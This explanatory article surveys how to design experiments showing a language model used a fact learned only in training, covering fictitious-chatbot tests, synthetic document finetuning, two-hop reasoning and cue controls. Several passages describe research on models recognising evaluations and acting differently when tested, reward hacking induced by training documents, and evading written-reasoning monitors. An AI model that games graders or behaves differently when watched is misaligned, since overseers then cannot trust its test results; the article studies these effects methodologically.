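# Experimental controls for showing that a language model used a fact learned only in training

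## What it means to use a fact learned only in training

A large language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next in a text. Developers first *pretrain* it on a vast and varied collection of documents, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The collection includes plenty of writing about language models, including research papers, code, news stories, and posts about how companies test their models and what sort of answer scores well. A model can therefore learn facts about its own situation that nobody set out to teach it. *Situational knowledge* is the information a model has about itself and its circumstances, such as what it is, who made it, and how people train, test and grade it.

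If a model has learned from a paper in its training data how a safety test works and which answers pass, it could pass the test the first time it meets it, however it behaves afterwards. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) described this scenario in *Taken out of context*, when it was still hypothetical, and thought that models at the time had weak situational awareness at best. The scenario is less hypothetical now. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activations (it scored above 0.7 at the best layer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model remarked too often that it was being evaluated. But a model may recognize a test prompt by how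 it looks, without relying on any particular training document, so these findings don't establish whether a given fact learned in training shaped a given answer.

Definitions of *situational awareness* tend to require that a model act on what it knows. For Berglund and colleagues, a situationally aware model knows in technical detail how developers build and test models like it, can recognise which stage of that process it is in, and has this knowledge in a "self-locating" form. They explain the last condition with an example adapted from philosophy, in which Brad Pitt wakes up with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He knows the fact but will not act on it until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Their formal version of the condition requires that if the model's knowledge implies that some output is the best one for it to give, it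 gives that output. The definition in the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) likewise requires self-knowledge, inference about one's situation, and action based on both. Requiring action is reasonable in a definition but awkward for an experimenter, because a model can hold a fact and never act on it. The term "situational knowledge" covers only whether the model holds the fact.

### Three ways to get a German answer

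*Out-of-context use* happens when a fact learned in training affects the output even though the prompt (the text the model receives when someone uses or tests it) does not state the fact. Berglund and colleagues give the example of a fictitious company, Latent AI, whose chatbot Pangolin answers in German. Someone asks a model, in English, how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather, and the model replies in German. This could happen in at least three ways.

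| | In the training data | In the prompt | Why the answer is in German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the prompt | Nothing about Latent AI | The question and an instruction to use German | The model obeys the instruction |
| Reproducing a memorised example | The same prompt, with its German answer | The question, no instruction | The model repeats the stored answer |
| Out-of-context use | One document linking Latent AI to Pangolin, another stating that Pangolin answers in German | The question, no instruction | The model joins the two facts and acts on them |

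The output is identical in all three rows. Checking the prompt rules out only the first, so an experimenter also has to know what was in the training data to tell the other two apart.

Berglund and colleagues also give a more exact definition. When a prompt *x* and a training document *d* are related in a way that only a good understanding of both would reveal, a model *M* reasons out of context if *d* influences its output *M*(*x*). They admit that they have no rigorous account of "good understanding", and that nearly everything a language model does draws on its training to some degree. The most useful part is a footnote with an example in which *d* is a paper about a dataset, *x* is an unlabelled item from that dataset, and the model uses the paper to help guess the label. This counts only if the model would not have guessed the same label had it not been trained on *d* or another document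 with the same information. Claiming that a model reasoned out of context therefore means comparing it with a model trained without that information, and this second model usually doesn't exist.

The term's meaning has changed a little since then. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) uses it for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning, and that reasoning does not appear in the context window (the text available to the model, including what it has already written). He gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined two facts from training without writing down the step between them.

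Under this usage, the model must not write out its *reasoning*. The 2023 definition puts more weight on the fact being absent from the prompt. Usually the reasoning and the fact are both missing, but a model can write out its reasoning before the answer, in a *chain of thought*, even when the prompt doesn't contain the fact. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, use the term for models that first think in a written scratchpad, since the facts still come from training. Evans acknowledges that other definitions exist.

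Out-of-context use, as defined above, allows a chain of thought. Berglund and colleagues excluded it for safety reasons. If a model had to write out its reasoning to exploit what it had learned, people monitoring that reasoning could step in. An experiment that permits written reasoning can still show that the model used the fact, but not that it could have done so without writing its reasoning out.

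### Teaching a model a made-up fact

Pretraining a large model twice, once with a certain paper and once without, would settle many of these questions, but it is far too expensive. Experimenters instead use *finetuning*, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of texts. They also make up the facts. If Pangolin is fictitious, the pretraining data should contain nothing about it, and the experimenters can read every text from which the model could have learned that Pangolin answers in German.

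It matters whether the training texts contain descriptions or demonstrations. A *description* states a fact or rule without showing anyone following it, such as "Pangolin answers in German". A *demonstration* shows the behaviour itself, such as an English question followed by Pangolin's German reply. A model that answers in German after seeing demonstrations is continuing a pattern. A model that has seen only descriptions has to get from a statement about the behaviour to the behaviour itself, which Berglund and colleagues describe as generalising from declarative to procedural knowledge.

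The line between describing a behavior and demonstrating it is not always clear. Hu and colleagues trained models on documents about the supposed tendency of Claude, Anthropic's model, to *reward hack*, meaning to get a high score in ways that defeat the purpose of the task. The documents discuss the tendency without giving examples of it, but a model might still imitate the behavior they describe. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used documents that cover what the *grader* (the automated process that scores a model's outputs) rewards and leave out how any model responds. They argue that if the documents had shown AI models adopting a coding style, the finetuned model could have imitated them, so a change in its own style would not have shown whether it aims for what the grader rewards.

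Both teams used *synthetic document finetuning* (SDF), which is finetuning on many machine-written articles, memos and papers that treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, lay out the steps:

1. The experimenters start from a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which the claim holds, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
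2. A language model generates a list of document types (news article, textbook, academic paper), then ideas for particular documents of each type, then the full documents, which it goes over once more to criticise and revise.
3. The experimenters finetune the target model to predict this text piece by piece, in the manner of pretraining.

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents to teach a model a single claim. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document, because without these steps the model brought up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

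Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is meant to teach a model to use a claim, not just repeat it. One false claim that Slocum and colleagues implanted was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. A model with a shallow grasp of this claim might only repeat it when asked about cake temperatures. So they also set tasks to which the claim was only indirectly relevant, such as writing code for a smart oven. Models trained by SDF generally used the implanted claims in these tasks, except when a claim was egregiously false, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. After comparing SDF with finetuning on rewordings of the universe context, the researchers attributed much of this result to the diversity of the SDF documents.

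### The fictitious-chatbot experiment

Two years earlier Berglund and colleagues had worked with single sentences, and the simplicity of their experiment makes it a good one to take apart. They invented seven chatbots, each with one job:

- Pangolin answers questions in German.
- Albatross answers questions incorrectly.
- Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective.
- Aardvark gives a country's international calling code.
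- Kakapo extracts the name from the input.
- Narwhal gives the sentiment of the input.
- Quokka responds to any input with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest".

They then finetuned GPT-3-175B, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on descriptions of these chatbots. It was a *base* model, meaning it had not been trained to follow instructions. The finetuning texts did not demonstrate any of the seven jobs.

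At test time the prompt named a chatbot and gave it an input such as "What's the weather like?", and the model had to supply the chatbot's reply. Pangolin's prompt never mentions German. This is a *one-hop* test, which needs only one fact learned in training. The table above shows the harder two-hop kind, where the prompt identifies the chatbot only by something like its maker's name. The experimenters tested each chatbot on 100 inputs, marked every reply right or wrong, mostly with simple automatic checks such as a language detector for Pangolin, and averaged the accuracy over the seven chatbots. They also chose a prompt that does not encourage a chain of thought. When they read ten replies per job, they found none in which the model recited the description before answering.

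The first version of the experiment failed. The finetuning set described each chatbot in a single sentence, repeated 300 times. The model scored at most 6% after up to five passes through this set, and it scored higher after one pass than after five. GPT-3 scored 2% without finetuning. Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference between 2% and 6% to noise in the automatic scoring of one of the seven tasks, and concluded that the model had not learned to act on the descriptions.

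In the second version, the experimenters used ChatGPT to turn a handful of handwritten variants of each description into 300 paraphrases, along the lines of "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and checked by hand that none included an example of the job. Accuracy rose to 17%. They also tried adding demonstrations for three other chatbots, whose jobs were not in the test, hoping to teach the model to follow the descriptions. Paraphrases alone raised accuracy above the baseline, but demonstrations alone did not. In a related run with both kinds of data, accuracy fell only modestly when ordinary web text made up 80% of the finetuning set.

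The 17% score is low, and because it is an average over seven jobs, it hides how the model did on each one. A model that did one job perfectly and failed the other six would score 14%. German, the standard illustration, was among the hardest jobs in the one-hop test. The improvement from the first version to the second is still informative. Both training sets contained the same seven facts, and the first gave the model plenty of exposure to them, so the first set probably lacked variety of phrasing.

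These results come from old models. GPT-3 was released in 2020, and LLaMA-1, the Meta model family the team also tested, in 2023. Accuracy rose with model size in both families, and Evans, who managed the 2023 project, now describes GPT-3 as much weaker than recent models at combining separately learned facts. The 17% figure is therefore not a good estimate of what a current system can do, though the experimental design is still useful.

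Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI ask the same sort of question about *reasoning models*, which write a long chain of thought before answering. They test copies of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through its reinforcement learning (training by reward), and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released openly. They teach these models facts about what the grader rewards and what other parties, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefer.

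They give two reasons for not putting these claims in the prompt. First, the claims are false and often implausible (one is that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular way of writing loops in code), so a model would probably not believe them if it read them in a prompt. Second, a capable model might recognise a stated grader preference as a test and do whatever it thinks the evaluator wants to see. They show hand-picked transcripts in which this happens, including one where the model treats the stated preference as a trap and sides with OpenAI's leadership. Out-of-context use was the ability under study in 2023, and here it is also a way to change what a model believes without making it suspect a test.

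### What else could explain the answer

Both the old and the new experiments must justify the inference that a particular fact, learned in training, caused a particular output. A German reply from Pangolin is consistent with this, but there are several other ways to get a good result, and more than one can apply at once. The prompt may contain a *cue*, anything that helps the model retrieve the fact or guess the wanted answer, such as the chatbot's name or a telling format. The model may be copying training text without using the fact; Evans concedes that researchers often cannot be sure a model has reasoned rather than memorised. Finetuning may have changed the model more generally, so that after hundreds of sentences about chatbots and German it drifts into German whichever chatbot it is playing. The baseline may be weak, so that the score looks good only because the comparison model, for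 unrelated reasons, had little chance of doing the task. Finally, the model may recall the fact without using it, answering "German" when asked which language Pangolin speaks but writing in English when asked for Pangolin's reply about the weather. A test made up only of the first kind of question would count this as a success, even though the fact did not affect how the model replied as Pangolin.

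## Cues in the test prompt

Pangolin's test prompt never mentions German, but it includes the name Pangolin, which also appeared in the finetuning sentences about answering in German. The shared name would somewhat help even a model that had learned only which words tend to occur together. When a prompt contains stronger cues, a German reply is weaker evidence that the model used the fact. The table ranks prompts from the strongest cues to the weakest.

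| What the prompt contains | Example | What the model must supply from training |
|---|---|---|
| The fact itself | "Answer the question in German" | Only the ability to write German |
| The name used in the training documents | "Pangolin is given the input ..." | The fact that Pangolin answers in German |
| An alias | "The AI assistant with a 64k context window is given the input ..." | The link from the alias to Pangolin, and the fact about Pangolin |
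| A neutral marker | An arbitrary tag, such as the letter K | What the tag means, and what follows from it |
| Nothing | "What's the weather like?" | The fact, and a reason to apply it here |

A prompt that states the fact doesn't test out-of-context use, but it makes a useful comparison. Berglund and colleagues gave their base models a written instruction for each job, after a few worked examples of other instructions. Accuracy was consistently higher than when the models had to get the job from their training. If a model fails even with the instruction in front of it, it probably can't do the job, and its failure under the harder prompts is poor evidence that it never learned the fact. (Newer models bring another difficulty, since they may treat a stated preference as a test.)

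Naming a source in the test prompt can help the model recall what it learned in training. Berglund and colleagues imagine a safety test in which the model is told in the prompt that the examples come from "Smith et al." and are designed to bring out harmful answers. A model trained on that paper could use the name to recall the paper and how to pass the test. They worry about the case where the prompt doesn't mention the paper, so the model has to work out which test it is taking before it can recall anything useful about it.

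### Replacing the name with an alias

Berglund and colleagues gave each chatbot two aliases so that the prompt could leave out its name. Pangolin, for example, was also "Latent's AI assistant" and "the AI assistant with a 64k context window". They added 200 documents per chatbot that connect the aliases to the name, for example by reporting that Latent had released Pangolin. None of these documents mentions the chatbot's job, and the documents that describe the job share no keywords with the prompt. This makes it a *two-hop* test, in which the model has to connect the alias to the name and the name to the job without writing down the intermediate step.

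The best model, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-1, scored 9%. Scores on most jobs were close to zero, except for replying in German, which the GPT-3 models did for most of the test questions under one prompt format. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain this. The finetuning must have contributed, since the prompt gives no reason to answer an English question in German. It is less clear whether the alias mattered. A model with a general habit of replying in German would also pass Pangolin's test and fail the other chatbots' tests, which is roughly the pattern in the scores. One way to find out is to keep the prompt format, substitute another chatbot's alias, and count the German replies.

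The largest GPT-3 model scored zero on German in the easier one-hop test under the default prompt format. It did better on the harder test because the wording around the question was different.

### The same model under seven prompts

Berglund and colleagues measured this effect in the one-hop test by asking the same finetuned models the same questions in seven formats. The scores below are averages over the seven jobs, for the four sizes of GPT-3. The default format scores 37% here, rather than the 17% achieved with paraphrases alone, because the finetuning set also included demonstrations for three other chatbots.

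| Prompt format | Largest | Second | Third | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The format of the training demonstrations, with room for a thought before the reply | 42% | 20% | 18% | 14% |
| "Pangolin is given the input ..." (the default) | 37% | 29% | 14% | 10% |
| "How would Pangolin respond to this?" | 34% | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| The input, then Pangolin's name and an opening quotation mark | 29% | 16% | 13% | 9% |
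| A line of Python code that calls Pangolin | 19% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| "How would Pangolin respond to this?" after a worked example | 8% | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| The Python format after a worked example | 5% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

The largest model scored best with the format it had seen in training. The layout is familiar, and it prompts the model to write something like "I must respond in German" before replying, so the reply can follow from written recall. The scores can't separate these two kinds of help, although the team found no significant advantage overall for prompts that sometimes bring out written reasoning. In the Python format, the name appears inside a line of code, just after a line in which another assistant adds two numbers. With the same weights, the model scores less than half as much in this format as in the training format.

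The most surprising results in the table come from the worked examples, each of which shows one of the other chatbots acting on its description. The experimenters meant them as a hint that the model should do likewise, but the largest model's accuracy fell from 34% to 8% in one format and from 19% to 5% in the other. Perhaps the model copied the job in the example. Since a prompt with more information can produce a lower score, ranking cues by what a success would prove doesn't predict how often models will succeed.

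An experimenter who used only the Python format would have concluded that the smallest model knew nothing about the chatbots. One who used only "How would Pangolin respond to this?" with a worked example would have found the third-largest model ahead of the second-largest, which no other format shows. If an experimenter tries many prompts and publishes only the best result, that result may be partly luck. The team chose the version of "How would Pangolin respond to this?" without the example in roughly this way, trying several wordings and keeping the one that scored best on a set of test questions. They did not choose the other formats by score. It is safer to fix several formats in advance, include some that look nothing like the training data, and report all the results. This is even more important for two-hop tests, because with German left out, only two of the formats in the two-hop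 test scored above zero.

### When a training document has already made the connection

Using an alias achieves little if some training document contains both the alias and the answer. If one of the finetuning texts had mentioned "Latent's new assistant, which replies in German", the model could answer a prompt about Latent's assistant from that fact alone, and the test would not require two-hop reasoning.

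This is very hard to rule out with real-world facts. Suppose a prompt asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year. A model may answer correctly without knowing when she was born, either because it saw her name near "United States" many times in training or because it guesses the United States, which is often the answer to questions of this kind. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, therefore leaves out questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

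Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, instead invented 693 chains of facts, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The researchers finetuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on questions and answers about these people, with 30 wordings of each. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") with its answer, to teach the models how to handle such questions. For the other 243, the training data contained only the two separate facts, and the researchers tested the models on the combined questions.

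The models had learned the single facts and did well on the combined questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer at once, they did no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could check, the correct answers were about as improbable as answers shuffled at random among the questions, so these models weren't narrowly missing the right city.

The researchers then put the two facts of each chain in the same training document, always in the order "Russ is married to Hay", then "Hay was born in Showing", and changed nothing else. Llama 3 8B now answered some of the combined questions correctly without writing any steps. It could also do this without finetuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed in with the facts of ten other chains.

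Balesni and colleagues count the same-document result as a success for unwritten reasoning, but the explanation they suggest makes that doubtful. If Russ and Showing occur in the same document, the model can learn in training to predict the second name directly from the first, and it may not need Hay. No training text answered the question about Russ's spouse, so the model did more than repeat an answer. But it may have made the connection during training, so an experimenter who wants to show that a model joined two facts during the test has to keep them in separate documents.

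In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) found that a connection made in training inflated one benchmark score. CaKE, a method for teaching models new facts, adds practice questions written by another language model. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 75% on a standard set of two-hop questions, compared with 71% for ordinary finetuning. Its gains came entirely from questions whose answer was already in the training text. On 213 questions where the new fact was only the first step and the answer had to come from something the model already knew, CaKE scored 27% and ordinary finetuning scored 30%.

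The divide is even sharper in models trained from scratch. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. For some of these people, the pretraining data also included texts that joined two relations without naming the person in between. With the best mixture of such texts, the models answered 76% of two-hop questions about people in this group who did not appear in the later question-and-answer training. For people whose biographies listed only single facts, accuracy was 1% to 2% under every mixture, although the models usually knew those facts. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found a similar divide using an artificial corpus. A standard transformer (the network design behind most language models) answered almost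 no two-hop questions if the linking entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example.

Models can still join some facts they learned separately. Balesni and colleagues also finetuned Llama 3 8B on facts linking invented people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They then asked for the release year of her favourite language, which the model could work out only by using what it had learned about Scala in pretraining. Without written reasoning, it answered about 20% of such questions correctly, averaged over 17 sets of facts. Pretraining had taught it only about 65% of the second facts, such as Scala's release year, so 20% is nearly a third of what it could reasonably have scored.

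Balesni and colleagues suspect that one real fact makes such a difference because a model that learns "Russ is married to Hay" stores Hay as a word to say, which is the wrong form for looking up anything about Hay. Shi has evidence for a version of this idea, from finetuned facts that lead to entities the model already knows. After a model had learned that someone was now a citizen of Japan, it often answered "Japan" when asked who heads the state of that person's country. Shi then replaced the model's internal representation of "that person's country" with the one it forms when it reads "Japan" in an ordinary sentence. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from between 21% and 28%, depending on the finetuning method, to about 55%. A training method built on the same idea reached 62% to 71% on three models, compared with 51% to 54% for the models on facts from their own pretraining.

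A model that has the fact and can do the reasoning can still fail a two-hop test because finetuning stored the fact in a form that is hard to use. The 9% in the chatbot experiment is therefore weak evidence about facts learned in pretraining. A success in a two-hop test with separate documents is much more informative than a failure.

### A marker that means nothing without the documents

An alias may have its own associations. "The AI assistant with a 64k context window" sounds like a technical product, and a model might answer more technically for that reason alone. A *neutral marker* is a label that would help a reader guess the wanted answer only if they had seen the training documents.

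In a hypothetical test, every prompt contains either the tag K or the tag R. According to the training documents, graders who prefer short answers read the requests tagged K, and ordinary customers read those tagged R. The prompt mentions neither graders nor length. If the model gives shorter answers when the tag is K, it may be using what it learned from the documents.

It may also be doing something else. Perhaps the letter K goes with short answers for some reason that nobody thought of. Perhaps finetuning on thousands of documents about short answers made all of the model's answers shorter. To deal with both possibilities, the experimenter tests two copies of the model, one finetuned on the documents and one not, under both tags. Suppose the shares of short answers come out like this (the numbers are invented too):

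| | Tag K | Tag R | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned on the documents | 46% | 18% | 28 points |
| Not finetuned on them | 20% | 14% | 6 points |

The estimate of how much the model used the fact is the difference between the two differences, 28 − 6 = 22 points. With *p* for the share of short answers:

*D* = [*p*(documents, K) − *p*(documents, R)] − [*p*(none, K) − *p*(none, R)]

To see why this works, suppose each share is a sum of up to four parts. The starting rate, *s*, is present in every share. The tag K adds *t* in both copies, and the general effect of finetuning adds *g* under both tags. Use of the fact adds *u*, but only when the model has learned from the documents and the prompt contains K. The top row of the table is then *s* + *t* + *g* + *u* and *s* + *g*, which differ by *t* + *u*. The bottom row is *s* + *t* and *s*, which differ by *t*. Subtracting the second difference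 from the first leaves *u*. In the example, *s* is 14, *t* is 6, *g* is 4 and *u* is 22.

Comparing only two of the four numbers leaves in an unwanted effect. The difference between the two copies under tag K is 26 points, which includes the general effect of finetuning. The difference between the two tags in the finetuned copy is 28 points, which includes the effect of the letter itself. The errors are small in this example, but knowing that requires all four numbers.

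This estimate is noisier because it contains the sampling error of four measurements. With 400 independent prompts in each cell, the standard error in the example is about 4 points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 14 to 30 points. That interval accounts only for variation from the choice of prompts. Finetuning the same model again on the same documents can give a somewhat different result, so the experimenter also needs several finetuning runs.

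The calculation also assumes that the parts add up. They won't if finetuning makes the model respond more strongly to tags of any kind. The letter K would then have a larger effect on the finetuned copy, and the excess would look like use of the fact. A better comparison copy is one finetuned on documents that mention both tags just as often but give them no meaning. The parts also don't add up when a share is near 0% or 100%, because it can't go past those limits.

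### Markers in real experiments

Several recent experiments have this structure, or most of it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes synthetic documents which state that language models write type hints in Python code if and only if AI researchers are evaluating them. (Type hints are optional labels for the kind of data a piece of code expects.) In one comparison, some system prompts (standing instructions that come before a user's message) present the model as deployed, and others present it as under evaluation. These prompts are not neutral, since a model learns a lot about evaluation in pretraining, but the link between evaluation and type hints comes from the documents.

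*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier model by Hua and colleagues whose cue is closer to a neutral marker. The model writes type hints in interactions it treats as evaluations, including any interaction with a certain evaluation company. The company is fictional, so its name can have this effect only because of the training.

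In their own experiment, Donnelly and colleagues made the answer arbitrary instead of the cue. They finetuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about X100, a fictional series of models that print the section sign (§) whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Nothing in ordinary text connects this sign with evaluation. They then tested the model with system prompts that gave it progressively more help. The table shows the share of responses that contained the sign on a multiple-choice exam (MMLU), reasoning tasks (BBH), an instruction-following test (IFEval), harmful requests (HarmBench) and real user conversations (WildChat).

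| Test | No system prompt | "X100" named | X100, told it is an evaluation | X100, told it is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| BBH | 60.6% | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
| IFEval | 0.7% | 2.8% | 51.4% | 0.0% |
| HarmBench | 0.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat | 7.7% | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

On HarmBench, including the name X100 in the prompt raised the frequency of the sign by 5 points, and adding the statement about evaluation raised it by another 89, so the model connects the sign with evaluation, not just with the name. But the sign stayed rare in two tests where models act through software tools, even when the prompt announced an evaluation (6.3% in one and 0.4% in the other).

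The difference between the last two columns is not a reliable measure of how far the documents shaped the model's behaviour, for two reasons. First, the team ran the original Qwen model only without a system prompt, so the two-by-two design is incomplete. That model printed the sign in fewer than 1% of its responses on every test, and the missing numbers are probably close to zero too, because a model that had never seen the documents would have little reason to print a section sign when told about an evaluation. The second and more serious problem is that the team also trained the model on edited versions of its own responses, to stop it from discussing evaluation in its reasoning. These responses had the sign on test questions and lacked it in ordinary conversations, so they showed the model when to print it. Donnelly and colleagues report that the model could already produce the sign at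 the right moments after training on the documents alone, but the percentages in the table come from the model after both stages.

Their results also depend heavily on the choice of the second marker. When the system prompt described the interaction as deployment, the model printed the sign in 98.3% of its MMLU responses, compared with 0.1% when the prompt ruled out an evaluation. Comparing "evaluation" with "deployment" would therefore have shown an effect of less than 2 points, while comparing "evaluation" with "not an evaluation" would have shown one of almost 100. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be under evaluation, so the word "deployment" need not stop the model from treating an exam question as a test. The tags K and R would have the same problem if the documents allowed a grader to read requests tagged R.

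### Prompts that seem to contain no cue

Without a system prompt, the input contained neither the name X100 nor any statement about evaluation, yet the model still printed the sign on nine out of ten MMLU questions. But MMLU questions look like exam questions, with lettered options and a set answer format. Before any of this training, the Qwen model often wrote in its reasoning that such questions seemed to come from a test, and Donnelly and colleagues found that the sign tended to appear on the same prompts that had drawn these remarks. The sign never appeared without a system prompt on HarmBench, where the requests look more like something a user might type.

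Some cues are harder to notice. The BBH prompts in this experiment all began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicted whether the sign would appear, with a score of 0.973 (guessing would give 0.5). The word may only reflect some other difference between the two groups of tasks. Either way, the BBH result alone cannot show whether a model recognises evaluations or reacts to a certain kind of opening.

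Deleting part of the prompt is an easy way to look for such cues. When Balesni and colleagues tested models on real-world questions such as "Who is the founder of the record label of The Centurians?", they also asked incomplete versions, with either the first entity or the first relation missing. If a model still answered correctly, it evidently didn't need both facts, so they dropped the question. The same method would work for the section sign. An experimenter could rewrite the MMLU questions as casual user questions, without the lettered options, and count how many of the signs remain.

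## Copying the training documents

An experimenter can strip every cue from the prompt and still get a misleading success if the training documents contain the answer. The model may repeat words it has read, or do what it has read about an AI doing. How much it can copy depends on the documents. Here are four ways of teaching a model about a chatbot that answers in German (all but the third example are invented):

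| What the documents contain | Example | What a copying model can do |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the answer | "Asked about the weather, Pangolin replied: Es ist sonnig" | Repeat the sentence |
| A demonstration with another question | A question about taxes, followed by a German reply | Continue the pattern |
| A description of the behaviour | "Pangolin answers in German" | Play the part described |
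| A statement about reward | "Graders give top marks to replies in German" | Very little, since nobody in the text answers in German |

In the chatbot experiment, playing a part described in the training documents is the ability under test. It becomes a rival explanation when the experimenter wants to draw a further conclusion, such as that the model tries to please its grader.

### A job whose answer is in its description

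One of the seven chatbots, Quokka, has a task that a model can do by copying text from its training documents. Quokka must respond to any input with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest", and its description contains that phrase. A model that has learned to produce the phrase after the name Quokka gets a perfect score without using the question. The other chatbots' descriptions give the kind of answer required but not the answer itself. For example, Aardvark's description mentions international calling codes but not the code for Zimbabwe.

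Berglund and colleagues published scores for each job, from the run that also included demonstrations for three other chatbots. The two columns of averages below show the means of those scores with and without Quokka, which their paper does not report.

| Model | Quokka | Average of all seven jobs | Average without Quokka |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, largest | 100% | 36% | 25% |
| GPT-3, second | 90% | 29% | 18% |
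| GPT-3, third | 80% | 13% | 2% |
| GPT-3, smallest | 60% | 10% | 2% |
| LLaMA-13B | 98% | 23% | 11% |
| LLaMA-7B | 76% | 22% | 13% |

The paper rounds the GPT-3 scores for single jobs to the nearest 10 points, so the last column could be off by up to 5 points for those models. Even allowing for that error, the two smallest ones got most of their score from Quokka, so there is little reason to think that they could act on a description.

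LLaMA-13B scores about 1 point higher than the smaller LLaMA model when Quokka is included and about 2 points lower when it is excluded. Both gaps are small and each score averages only three finetuning runs, so the safest reading is that these two models show no improvement with size once Quokka is excluded.

The Quokka result also casts doubt on the 17% that the largest GPT-3 model scored with paraphrases and no demonstrations. If the model did as well on Quokka in that run as in this one, Quokka accounted for 14 of the 17 percentage points, and the model averaged only about 3% on the other six jobs.

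Much of the evidence remains, though. In the run with demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right calling code 60% of the time and the right antonym 70% of the time, and the second-largest scored 40% on both. LLaMA-7B scored 51% on antonyms. The descriptions did not contain these answers, so the models must have combined the description of the job with something learned in pretraining. Larger GPT-3 models also still do better, although the improvement now looks like a jump between the third-largest model and the second-largest rather than a steady increase.

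The Quokka scores are still useful because they show that a model could match the right phrase to the right name under a prompt format it had not seen in training. But this tests retrieval, and averaging the scores with those from the other tasks hides how little some of the models could do.

### Answers that are not in the documents

A simple defence against copying is to choose questions whose answers never appear in the finetuning texts, and to search those texts to make sure. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) covers a particularly clean case, in which the training texts specify a procedure without showing how it runs on any concrete input. If a model trained on such texts gives the right result for an input, it can't have copied that result from them.

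This defence works against repeated wording but not imitated behaviour. For example, a model trained on German replies about taxes can write a German reply about the weather that appears nowhere in its training data. Researchers can also easily forget to check the model's written reasoning, where copied words may look like thought. Hu and colleagues used a language model to search their models' scratchpads for reasoning about how to maximise reward. It flagged a high rate in one of the weaker models, which they had trained on documents stating that Claude never reward hacks. When they read the transcripts, they found that this model was mostly recalling facts from the documents, not reasoning about the request.

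A model can copy wording from its training documents and still act against it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught a model a fictional set of rules in which price plays no part. After some further reinforcement learning, the model sometimes quoted the rules word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest option anyway. Finding a sentence from the training documents in a model's reasoning therefore shows that the model learned the sentence, but not that the sentence affected its decision.

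### Descriptions with demonstrations hidden inside them

A text that looks like a description can still contain a demonstration. For example, "Pangolin answers in German, as when it told a user 'Es ist sonnig'" describes the behavior and also demonstrates it. Berglund and colleagues checked their paraphrases for demonstrations by hand, which was feasible with 300 short texts for each chatbot but is not feasible with tens of thousands of synthetic articles.

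Baines and colleagues tested how much such hidden demonstrations matter in *midtraining*, an extra stage of training on documents that comes after pretraining and usually before the model learns to follow instructions. Their documents describe an invented world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. In one set, the dispatchers follow a Charter with seven rules for choosing a crew, based on factors such as skill and how often each crew has sailed, but never on cost. In another set, called Coin, the dispatchers pick the cheapest crew.

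The experiment then went as follows:

1. The researchers trained a model on one set of documents, mixed with ordinary text.
2. They taught it to follow instructions.
3. They finetuned it on 8,192 sample assignments in which the Charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. These samples teach the task without showing which policy to follow.
4. They tested it on assignments where the two policies disagree.

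About half of the Charter documents contain a worked example, in which someone applies the rules to named crews. The rest discuss the rules in general terms. The researchers replaced the worked examples with an equal amount of general discussion and compared the results. Gemma 3 12B (an open model from Google) chose the Charter's crew in 65% of the test cases when trained with the worked examples and in 37% when trained without them. A control model trained on unrelated text chose it in 22%. The worked examples accounted for 28 of the 43 percentage points that the Charter documents added.

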